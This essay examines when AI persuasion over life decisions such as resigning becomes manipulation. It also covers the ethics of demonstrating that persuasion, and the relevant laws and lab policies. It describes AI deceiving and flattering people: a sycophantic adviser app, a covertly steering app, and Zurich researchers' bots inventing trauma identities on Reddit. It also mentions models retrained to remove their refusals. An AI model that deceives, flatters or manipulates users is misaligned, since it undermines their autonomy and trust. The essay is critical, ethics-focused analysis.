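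Paul's argument is also controversial. Some philosophers think people can learn enough about an unfamiliar life by asking those who have lived it, so Nora could talk to nurses. Silver (2026) notes that others think standard decision theory can handle transformative choices, but that the ethical implications remain open. Many resignations also aren't transformative. If Nora moves to another accounting firm for more money, she can judge the result by much the same values as before.

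Farbod Akhlaghi proposes a right to "revelatory autonomy", roughly a right of people to discover for themselves who they will become through such choices. This would give others a duty not to interfere. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* objects that he gives little argument for the right beyond calling it highly plausible. Even if the right exists, it is hard to see why giving Nora reasons would violate it, since she still makes the choice.

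The best way to avoid the circularity is to ask the person before trying to influence them. Howard's parents can't ask a baby, but an app can ask Nora whether she wants advice, arguments for one side or a daily push. The app won't yet have shaped her answer, and she can know what kind of influence she is agreeing to even though she can't fully know what her new life will be like.

### One resignation, four apps

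Suppose that Nora's app is one of the following:

- **The adviser.** Nora asks for help deciding. The app discusses both sides, then openly argues that she should leave.
- **The coach.** Nora has decided to leave but keeps putting it off, so she asks for a push. The app reminds her every day and makes her feel guilty for stalling.
- **The recruiter.** The owner earns a fee when a user takes a new job, and the app tells users this at the start.
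- **The undercover app.** The app claims to be neutral, but its makers have told it to get people to resign. They earn nothing from this and sincerely believe that most people stay in bad jobs too long.

| App | Is the influence hidden? | Is there trickery or pressure? | Would its designers accept it? | Would Nora endorse it if she understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | No | No, if its reasons are sound | Yes | Probably |
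| Coach | No | Pressure, at her request | Probably | Yes, unless she changes her mind |
| Recruiter | No, if the notice is clear | Trickery, if the fee slants the advice | Many wouldn't | Only if the fee makes no difference |
| Undercover app | Yes | Trickery about its purpose | Its sincere makers would | Probably not |

Nora could be glad that she resigned in all four cases, so her gladness can't tell us which app wronged her.

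An honest adviser is acceptable under all the tests. But suppose the adviser is sycophantic, and argues for leaving only because Nora began by complaining about her boss. It would have told her to stay if she had begun by praising her pension. Nobody intended to hide this, so Susser and colleagues wouldn't call it manipulation. But Nora would be unlikely to endorse it if she found out, and a company that knew about it would be careless in Klenk's sense. Those two tests seem closer to the truth here, because Nora asked for help deciding and the adviser only repeated the mood she was in when she asked.

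The coach uses guilt, which many philosophers count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case: a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her into not going back. The friend's action seems justified overall, although it would have been better to find another way. Nora's request makes the coach easier to defend. Under Noggle's newer theory, the coach may not be manipulating her, because it helps her follow her own judgement.

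Nora may tell the coaching app to stop because she has cold feet, or because her husband has just lost his job. If the app stops when it should have continued, she can still resign next month, but if it wrongly continues, she may lose an income her family needs. So it should stop, even if its arguments are excellent. Continuing to argue after a clear request to stop can wrong a person even without manipulating her.

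In the recruiter case, whether the persuasion is wrong depends on how the fee changes the advice. A farmer who urges a stranger to eat more fruit gives the same advice a doctor might, and his interest in selling fruit doesn't make it bad. But Nora can't tell from a notice about the fee which of the app's sentences it has affected. The owner could check for an effect by running the same conversations through a version of the app that earns nothing and comparing how often each version recommends leaving.

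The tests give the most conflicting results for the undercover app. Its makers would let someone do the same to them, so they satisfy the designers' rule, and they could use the secrecy exception to excuse the rest. But their sincerity doesn't protect Nora, who thinks she is getting a neutral opinion and has no reason to look for a slant. If they have good reasons for her to leave, they can state their aim and give her those reasons.

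### Doctors, friends and silence

None of this means that an app should avoid influencing life decisions. Doctors urge patients to accept treatment, charities ask for money, and a good friend tells a woman to leave a partner who hits her. According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and the opposite vice is withholding helpful advice or letting a drunk friend drive home. A chatbot that answered a user's description of violence with "only you can decide" would fail that user by withholding helpful advice.

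Complete neutrality may also be impossible. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and there is some evidence that more patients choose surgery when they hear the survival figure. Even if she gives both figures, she has to say one first. An app that discusses Nora's job must likewise put something first.

Deliberate framing can be manipulation even though some framing is inevitable. In the encyclopedia's example, a man on a crowded train can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door to make him miss a job interview. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't settle which figure the surgeon should give first. An app can at least reduce the problem by asking Nora to list her own reasons before it offers any.

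Doctors and friends also have safeguards that apps usually lack. A doctor can lose her licence for reckless advice. A friend knows Nora's circumstances and may lose the friendship if he misleads her. A friend with a bias towards quitting advises only a few people, but a popular app with the same bias reaches millions. Charities are openly partisan, which is acceptable largely because everyone knows what they are for. These differences are good reasons to hold apps to a higher standard, but not to ban them from giving advice.

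### Too many claims to check

AI seems to persuade largely by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation in the experiments with debaters. If Nora spent two minutes checking each one, she would need well over an hour for a conversation that lasted 14 minutes. So although the app seems to appeal to her reason by making claims she could examine, in practice she has to trust it, and the number of reasons may impress her more than any one of them.

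Trusting a speaker without checking their claims is reasonable when the speaker is reliable, or when someone else would catch the mistakes. Patients, for example, rarely check what their doctors tell them, and they are usually right not to. But in the debating experiments, false claims seemed about as persuasive as true ones, which suggests that listeners were responding to something other than the quality of the evidence. A persuader who knows this and makes many claims without caring whether they are true is manipulating people in Klenk's sense, even if every sentence looks like an argument.

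Checking the claims for accuracy wouldn't completely solve the problem, because an app could give Nora thirty true reasons to resign and leave out that she will lose a large bonus if she goes before March. Jones and Bergen say there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and they give the selective use of facts as an example. The omission is hidden influence if Nora asked the app for help deciding, but if it has told her that it is arguing for one side, she knows to look for the other.

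Spahn (2011), in *And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion…?*, places persuasion between manipulating people and convincing them, and judges persuasive technology by discourse ethics, a theory about what speakers owe their listeners. Speakers plausibly owe listeners a real chance to question what they are told. For a life decision, that means an app should make fewer claims, give sources for them, and leave the person enough time to discuss them with someone else.

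This could make the app less persuasive, as slower and shorter replies did in the debating experiments. But the slower AI also had room for fewer good reasons, so that result doesn't prove that the AI's lead came from overwhelming people. A fairer test would give two groups the same claims, let one group check them for a day, and compare how many people in each were still convinced.

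## The ethics of demonstrating persuasive power on people

The only way to prove that an AI is persuasive is to let it persuade someone. Most of the researchers discussed so far paid adults who had agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich instead tested AI on people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

### Invented people on r/changemyview

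The team chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary the researchers released anonymously, describes how they posted AI-written comments from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members.

The researchers randomly sorted posts into three groups. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the AI drafted 16 replies, a model picked the best one in a knockout contest, and an account posted it after a delay, often about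 15 minutes.

A researcher checked the comments for harm but let a great deal through. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces a post in which the forum's moderators listed examples. The AI had claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The AI gave itself an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. A language model has no such experience, so these claims were false even where the rest of the argument was sound.

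### What the 18% means

Posters gave a delta to 18% of the AI replies that drew on personal information, 17% of those based on the post alone, and 9% of those from the specially trained model. Human comments earned one just under 3% of the time. The gap between 18% and 17% could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that profiling people, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, made the AI more persuasive.

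The comparison with humans has several problems. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded 583 because the posts had since been deleted. Kevin Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, argues that this could explain the whole effect, since the remaining discussions may be the ones in which the AI did well. I think this claim is too strong, as some arithmetic shows.

 

If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its overall rate would have been 6.6%, more than twice the human rate, though its lead would have been only a third as large. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of just under 8%.

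Munger's objection about effort is harder to answer. Many people on Reddit quickly write a sentence or two, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts, with a median length of 226 words. The researchers reported that the personalised version outperformed 99% of the forum's users and 98% of its experienced ones, and they linked this result to levels of persuasion that some experts associate with existential risk. Munger calls the percentile meaningless because the comparison controls for neither effort nor truth. A human willing to invent the ideal life story for every argument might also earn more deltas.

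A delta is also a modest achievement, since it shows only that someone reconsidered part of an opinion on a forum they had joined to have their opinions challenged. The researchers' example is a discussion about paying some teachers more than others. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that some of the posters may themselves have been AIs.

The researchers say that no user raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, which they take as a hint that bots could blend into online communities. But members who suspected a bot had a reason to keep quiet, since the moderators had to assure them, when revealing the experiment, that discussing the fake accounts wouldn't break the forum's rules. The bots also didn't blend in very well, because Reddit had already removed roughly 20 of the 34 accounts for violating its terms.

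### Advice without force

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team had applied for ethics approval in April 2024 as part of a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Only one of the project's four studies used bots, and the university's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers ignored the last point by using undisclosed AI, which the forum banned. They could do so because the committee's advice wasn't legally binding.

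The researchers gave a different account, saying the committee had approved their approach and "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical" (The Post, 2025). Both accounts could be accurate, since a committee can accept that researchers won't ask each person beforehand and still expect them to follow the forum's rules. The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

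Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university holds the researchers responsible because, it says, the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. The article also reports that the university plans stricter reviews, but these won't help much if researchers can still ignore the advice or change the method later.

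The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators replied that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments on communities.

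The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish. The press had already reported their main figures, so this decision did not keep the results from the public. It may still deter other researchers, which was what the moderators wanted.

### Did the researchers have to deceive people?

The researchers defended the study by saying that the subject was important to society, that forum members ask for counterarguments, and that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* quotes their reply to critics: "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks." They had a point about earlier research, since paid participants who know that researchers are watching may not behave as they would at home. It is worth knowing whether AI persuades people who are simply using a website.

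Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepts that research of high social value can justify deception. But she told The Post that informed consent supports respect for people and their autonomy, and that researchers should involve the communities they study. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the researchers did wrong not only by deceiving members but also by deliberately breaking the rules on which members had built their trust in one another. He also called the study's scientific quality dubious and said "bad science is bad ethics". A study that can't answer its question has few benefits to weigh against the harm it does.

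Some of the harm fell on people who never received an AI comment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researcher Sarah Gilbert asks whether members will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. Debriefing members can't repair this damage, because learning about the bots is what makes them distrustful. Keeping the experiment secret would have been worse, so the researchers had left themselves no good way to end it.

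The moderators pointed to a less harmful method. OpenAI had tested its models on downloaded discussions from the same forum, without posting anything there. Munger thinks the live version added only that the posters believed they were talking to humans, so its extra realism depended on deceiving them.

The researchers could also have asked for volunteers who agreed to receive some AI comments over the next few months without being told which ones. Members would have known what they were agreeing to, but they couldn't have treated the AI comments differently. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, but in the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the AI was persuasive even though most people recognised it as an AI.

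The moderators say they would have refused permission for the experiment. A Retraction Watch reader commented that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking, and suggested that the researchers could have started their own forum with looser rules. Too few people would probably have joined, which the reader took as a sign that the researchers were exploiting the work other people had put into building a community.

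Facebook faced similar criticism in 2014, after it covertly altered thousands of news feeds to test how positive or negative posts from friends affected users' moods. According to Swissinfo, the company said the experiment was important for understanding its service, but later admitted going about it the wrong way. Facebook at least used posts by people's real friends on a feed it already controlled, whereas the Zurich team posted as invented people on a forum whose rules forbade it.

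None of this rules out field experiments in general. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias have no doubt that the Zurich experiment was unethical, but they defend transparent experiments that serve the public.

### Reasons to demonstrate

Watching an AI change someone's mind might get lawmakers' attention when a chart of survey ratings may not, because people tend to discount dangers they haven't seen and lawmakers have plenty of other problems. But a stunt is a poor way to inform them, because its organisers will naturally show the most striking case, while a trial reports the average. A stunt can also draw attention to the wrong thing. Most coverage of the Zurich experiment was about the researchers' conduct, and a lawmaker could easily have concluded that the problem was reckless academics.

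A better reason is that people who design safeguards need measurements. Hackenburg and colleagues found that shorter, slower replies eliminated their AI's lead over coached debaters, which nobody could have known without testing it. The petition experiments also gave companies a reason not to rely on attitude surveys. In the second one, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies and found that supplying information about the issue was the most effective at changing attitudes but the least effective at getting signatures.

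This argument justifies a demonstration only if the result could change what someone does. If a company should add a waiting period before its AI gives drastic advice, whether the AI persuades 5% of people or 10%, it doesn't need to experiment on people's marriages to find out which figure is right.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with voters. If researchers stopped, the people running these operations would still learn what works, and everyone else would know less. Researchers may study persuasion on people who agree to it, but the existence of these operations doesn't entitle them to experiment on anyone else.

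One reader of Retraction Watch thought the researchers might have argued that the forum was already full of bots, so adding theirs did little harm. The reader who had proposed a separate forum objected to outsiders deciding that a community is so rotten that its rules don't matter. If the forum was already full of bots, the researchers could also have studied those instead of adding more.

### Reasons to hold back

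A debriefing can only undo harm that can be undone by giving people information. It works well for someone who believes a false answer in a quiz, but less well for someone who has signed a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed everyone, and participants could abandon the signing process at any point, but learning afterwards what the AI was doing doesn't by itself remove a signature. The signatures also helped causes that other people may oppose, although the effect on politics was surely tiny.

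On r/changemyview, the public announcement couldn't reach people who had left the forum. Those who saw it had to work out whether a comment from months earlier had affected them, and which of their opinions to reconsider.

Another objection is that nobody can fully consent to an influence they can't foresee, but people can agree to a kind of influence without knowing its content. Taken literally, the objection would also rule out consent to therapy or university. The Retraction Watch reader mentions the ethicist Sissela Bok, who argues that a society can approve of secret war plans in general without seeing any particular plan. In the same way, a volunteer could agree to two weeks of one-sided arguments about her career from a persuader that may flatter her.

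Withdrawal is a more serious problem than consent at the start. Participants can normally protect themselves by leaving, but the decision to leave depends on the same judgement that the AI is trying to influence. In the experiments on companion apps, a single message delayed people who had said goodbye. If an AI is as persuasive as researchers hope to prove, it might talk participants out of quitting the study. The right to withdraw therefore becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more persuasive and participants need more protection, so somebody else must be able to end the conversation.

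Demonstrating that AI is "three to six times as persuasive as humans" warns regulators, but it also advertises the technology to dishonest marketers. Publishing the conversations along with how far each one moved the listener may also provide material for training a more persuasive model. The Zurich team tried a similar approach by training a model on successful comments, but that model did worst of the three, so such material isn't automatically useful.

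Publishing records of conversations about political opinions probably adds little danger, because anyone with enough money could pay for far more conversations than the 2026 contests produced. Publishing records of which conversations got people to resign or leave a partner would be more dangerous, because those records would be much harder to obtain in any other way.

### Proof at other people's expense

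These arguments conflict most sharply over life decisions. A demonstration has to change something that matters in a person's life to convince sceptics, and that makes it unsafe. If an AI persuades someone to give away a pound, a sceptic can reasonably say that a pound is easy to give away. This objection gets weaker as the sum approaches a month's salary, but losing that much does the participant real harm.

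We can estimate the damage. Suppose 20% of a group would resign within a year anyway, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the AI's effect.

| Share who resign with the AI | People needed in each group | Extra resignations the trial causes |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | About 25,000 | About 250 |
| 25% | About 1,100 | About 55 |
| 30% | About 290 | About 30 |

Detecting a small persuasive effect takes a huge trial, which ends up changing more decisions than a small trial of a more persuasive AI. A trial is therefore hardest to justify when the AI's effect is small, which is also when the result would be least alarming. But even 30 people leaving their jobs is too many if they would have been better off staying.

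Researchers can sometimes avoid this conflict, because changing someone's decision doesn't always harm them. They can also raise the stakes gradually, say from £1 to £10 to £100, and check whether the AI's effect shrinks. In the first petition experiment, participants gave about 5% more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition after talking to the AI. Those with a bonus of £2 to £4 gave 12p more, a similar share. Four pounds is far too little to show where people begin to resist, but repeating the experiment with larger sums would be informative even if they stayed far below a salary.

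### What other designs could prove

An AI could help people do something they have already chosen to do. A smoker who wants to stop could ask it to persuade her every day for a month, and researchers could use a breath test to check whether she had stopped. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, would get the same help later. Munger's rule is that a field experiment is ethical if its treatments are, and this one would pass. A positive result would show that AI can affect a serious decision, but a sceptic could say that the smokers already wanted to stop.

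Undecided people would provide a tougher test. Levitt's coin tosses changed real decisions with the participants' consent, and an AI study could work similarly. People torn about resigning would agree to let a coin choose which side the AI argues for. A comparison group would get only the coin toss, to isolate the effect of the AI's arguments. Participants would know that the AI was arguing only one side and had no stake in the outcome.

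This is probably the best available test on actual life decisions, but it carries risks. Participants can easily ignore a coin toss, but a persuasive AI might lead them to disregard something important they know about their own lives. Researchers would need to exclude anyone for whom one option is clearly dangerous, such as someone deciding whether to return to a violent partner.

Researchers could test resistance to persuasion by recruiting volunteers who promise not to give in. The Manifold market was an informal version with one volunteer and human persuaders. A proper experiment might give several hundred people £200 each and have them promise to keep it for a week. An AI would then try to talk one group into giving the money away, a professional fundraiser would try with a second group, and a third group would have no persuader. The third group is essential because people often break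 promises to themselves without any persuasion.

This would test something close to what the Manifold writer meant by superhuman persuasion, and nobody could lose more than the £200. But people who sign up may be unusually stubborn, or may secretly like the idea of losing to a machine. They would also be giving up a gift, which hurts less than losing savings.

Researchers can simulate human subjects instead of recruiting them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes FAR.AI's test of ten models on 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to kidnapping. GPT-4o played a persuadee who initially doubted the claim, and also judged whether each message from the model being tested was an attempt to persuade.

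In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, all ten models tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and even the relatively cautious Claude 4 Opus tried about 30% of the time on the worst ones. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the worst topics, but almost never refused after the researchers retrained it to remove its safeguards. They reported the results to Google, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics, an improvement that didn't require any human to listen to the arguments.

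Kowal and colleagues measured whether models try to persuade rather than whether they succeed, partly because they doubt that a language model can stand in for a human listener. OpenAI has run tests that measure success, but only at getting another model to donate money or say a particular word. Testing willingness is still useful for life decisions because it could show whether a chatbot will agree to talk a user out of taking prescribed medication. A developer should fix that regardless of how often the chatbot would succeed.

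With any of these designs, researchers can withhold their instructions and transcripts. This makes copying harder and protects participants' privacy, but others then have to take the result on trust. Jaidka and Ahmed could find out how often the AI claimed personal experience only because the comments from r/changemyview had been released. Giving the full material to a few independent reviewers and publishing the numbers would largely avoid both problems.

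| Design | What it could prove | Main risk | What a sceptic could still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real stakes with debriefing | AI changes minor acts | Small losses, and signatures that remain | The stakes are trivial |
| Goals the participant chose | AI helps people carry out serious decisions | Pressure that continues after a change of heart | They wanted to do it anyway |
| Undecided volunteers, side chosen by coin | AI's arguments change life decisions | A worse choice for some participants | They could have gone either way |
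| Volunteers who promise to resist | AI overcomes a deliberate resolution | A capped loss, and embarrassment | They could afford to lose |
| Simulated persuadees | A model is willing to try | Published instructions that others can misuse | No human gave in |

### Conditions for an acceptable demonstration

Participants should know beforehand that someone will try to change their minds, on what subject, for how long and with what kinds of methods. Researchers may hide which persuader a participant gets, but not that the study aims to persuade them. If the experiment takes place in a community, its moderators should also agree, because some of the burden falls on members who aren't taking part.

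The AI should not lie or invent an identity. This restriction would probably weaken the demonstration less than one might expect, since telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers would also have much less to correct afterwards.

The result should be one that the participant has chosen, that the researchers can reverse or compensate for, or that the participant is truly undecided about. Researchers should screen out people in crisis. Someone who doesn't stand to benefit from a dramatic result should monitor the conversations and be able to stop them. A filter like the one Luettgau and colleagues used is a good start, but it can't detect when a person needs to leave the study.

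The experiment should also be good enough to justify the trouble it causes people. That requires a control group, a preregistered analysis and a question whose answer would affect some safeguard. If the researchers change their method, the ethics committee should review the experiment again and be able to stop it.

The Zurich experiment fails nearly all of these conditions. The 2026 contests do much better, since participants were paid and little was at stake. The petition experiments fail one condition because the researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, but the low stakes and the debriefing make this easier to excuse.

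No experiment could meet these conditions and also show that an AI can talk contented people out of their marriages, or persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. People who demand that proof before supporting any safeguards are therefore asking researchers to do something seriously wrong. We will have to decide on precautions against the most dangerous kinds of persuasion using less direct evidence, such as how the effect changes as the stakes rise, how often determined volunteers give in, and what court records show about people who have already been harmed.

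## What laws, research rules and company policies allow

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for proof that AI can change life decisions. The European Union has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, and several American states now regulate chatbots that form relationships with their users. The rules depend heavily on who does the persuading. A university usually has to satisfy an ethics board before it runs a persuasion experiment, while a company can usually sell a persuasive app without doing so. A laboratory that measures its own model's persuasive power mostly follows rules it wrote itself.

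### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans companies from selling or using an AI system if three things are true of it:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
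3. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The best guide to them is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are non-binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

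The Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or a weakness. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, so the ban could apply even if a chatbot learned it from training on human ratings. Susser and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly, requiring an intention to hide the influence. A company has a defence if the manipulation is incidental and it has taken suitable precautions, but it would have trouble using that defence if it knew its chatbot flattered people into bad decisions and did nothing. Being open about a technique isn't a complete defence either, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

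The second condition looks almost impossible to prove for any one person, but the Commission borrows an easier test from consumer law. Regulators only have to show that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did, and they normally consider the average member of the group it targets. So they could act without a huge trial, although they would have to rely partly on existing experiments, few of which measured life decisions.

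The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission suggests considering how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. It gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers this lawful under Article 5, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Many philosophers would say that the chatbot still manipulates its users, but the ban only covers manipulation that is significantly harmful.

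EU consumer law has no such threshold of harm and forbids misleading or aggressive business practices in general. However, it covers commercial decisions, such as buying a subscription, rather than personal ones, such as leaving a husband.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans harmful AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Regulators don't have to show that the AI impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as such a situation, but loneliness can't. Regulators would have to use the first ban against a companion app that exploits people's loneliness.

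### Exemptions for research and testing

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission says researchers may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI, so a university can legally test techniques that a company couldn't sell.

The law is less clear when the university uses a commercial model, as most of the persuasion experiments did. OpenAI didn't develop GPT-4o solely for research. The researchers could argue that their system is the model combined with the instructions and website they set up for the study. That seems reasonable to me, but the Commission's examples don't settle the question.

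Another exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission explicitly allows developers to experiment at this stage with techniques that might be illegal in a consumer product. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Asking paid volunteers to divide imaginary money between invented funds is plausibly a simulation, but quietly giving a tenth of an app's users a more persuasive model is a real-world test. The Act's special rules for real-world tests require participants' free and informed consent.

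Even exempt research must comply with data protection law, and the Commission expects it to meet recognised ethical standards. This matters for personalised persuasion because a profile of someone's politics or health is personal data, even when academic researchers compile it.

### Companion chatbots in the United States

American states have mostly regulated companion chatbots, mainly to protect children. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on these chatbots, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and they must have a protocol for users who mention suicide. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses,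 whichever is higher.

Nothing in this law limits persuasion. An earlier draft would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the legislature dropped that part. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, also focuses on disclosure and self-harm, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

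Washington and Oregon passed broader laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the differences. Washington's is the closest to a rule against manipulation. Under the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, operators must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the examples of imitating a romantic partner and telling users they have to buy something to keep the relationship going. But this rule protects only minors. Adults get a notice, at the start and every three hours, that they are talking to an AI.

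I doubt these notices reduce persuasion much. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the AI outperformed humans even when participants recognised it as an AI. The AI that beat champion debaters needed about 14 minutes, so a user could change her mind and act on it long before the first reminder at three hours.

California went further on 10 September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). It replaces the earlier law's rules for minors, and most of it applies from July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must try to prevent chatbots from, among other things, flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely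 on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging them from taking breaks or telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

These are roughly the behaviours that worried researchers in the experiments on emotion, where most participants were adults. Some adults may benefit too, because operators that don't check users' ages must treat everyone as a child. But most operators will presumably check, since the default settings for children limit use to two hours a day.

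The main protection for adults in the United States is the general law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A regulator could try to apply this test to a chatbot that pressures people into ruinous decisions, but it is unclear whether the case would succeed. The company would reply that users could have ignored the advice, and it might also claim that the chatbot's words are protected speech.

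### When ethics boards allow deception

Federally funded research on people in the United States falls under regulations called the Common Rule, and many universities apply similar standards to their other studies. An ethics board can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver and won't harm participants' rights or welfare. If the study uses data that identify people, researchers must also show that they need identifiable data. Where appropriate, they must give participants more information afterwards.

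Minimal risk means roughly the risk of ordinary life. A ten-minute chat about pensions easily qualifies. When a study tries to talk people into resigning, a review board should count the resignations it would cause if it succeeded. The researcher could argue that this risk is also ordinary because friends often urge each other to quit, but the board should still consider the resignations that would happen only because of the study.

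People disagree more about the practicability condition. The Zurich team said that asking for consent first would have made its experiment unfeasible. Some review boards might accept that argument if asking would make people's answers less realistic, while others would require the study to be nearly impossible with consent. The second reading seems better to me, because almost any persuasion study is more realistic when people don't know about it.

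The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists deceive people who have agreed to take part in a study if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive participants about research they expect to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. A board could approve the petition experiments under these rules, since participants had consented to a study and risked very little. A board would find it much harder to approve a study that hid the purpose of a conversation about someone's marriage.

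A private app maker usually doesn't need approval from an ethics board. The Common Rule applies to federally funded research, and it defines research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A company that tests which of two farewell messages keeps users on its app longer has no federal grant and only wants to learn about its own app. Cornell researchers worked on a study in which Facebook altered people's news feeds, but Cornell University decided that its board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data.

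Whether an experiment gets reviewed can depend on who runs it, even if the users and the messages are the same. Adam's Law partly addresses this for children, but there is no equivalent for adults. Under the law, operators will have to assess the risks before they release a new companion chatbot, and independent auditors will check their compliance.

### What the laboratories have promised

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version focused on capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bad life decisions would rarely cause that much harm. If a chatbot persuaded a million people to quit their jobs and each lost $20,000, the total loss would be $20 billion, still below OpenAI's threshold.

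OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, its guidelines for how models behave, and investigations of influence operations. This may be a sensible way to handle misuse, but it gives outsiders less information. OpenAI's earlier system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, included a persuasion rating, which was "medium" for both GPT-4o and o1. The GPT-5 card from August 2025 had none.

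Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. This is compatible with that model's success at getting people to switch between funds, because the funds were invented and nobody lost any savings. A model can therefore be very persuasive in an experiment and still be far below the company's limit.

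Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its October 2024 scaling policy, but judged that the capability was too poorly understood for a firm commitment. It mainly restricts how its models are used. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, the company tells the model not to manipulate users against their own interests, for example with false urgency or threats, even if the business deploying it asks it to. Claude can still write a one-sided essay on request.

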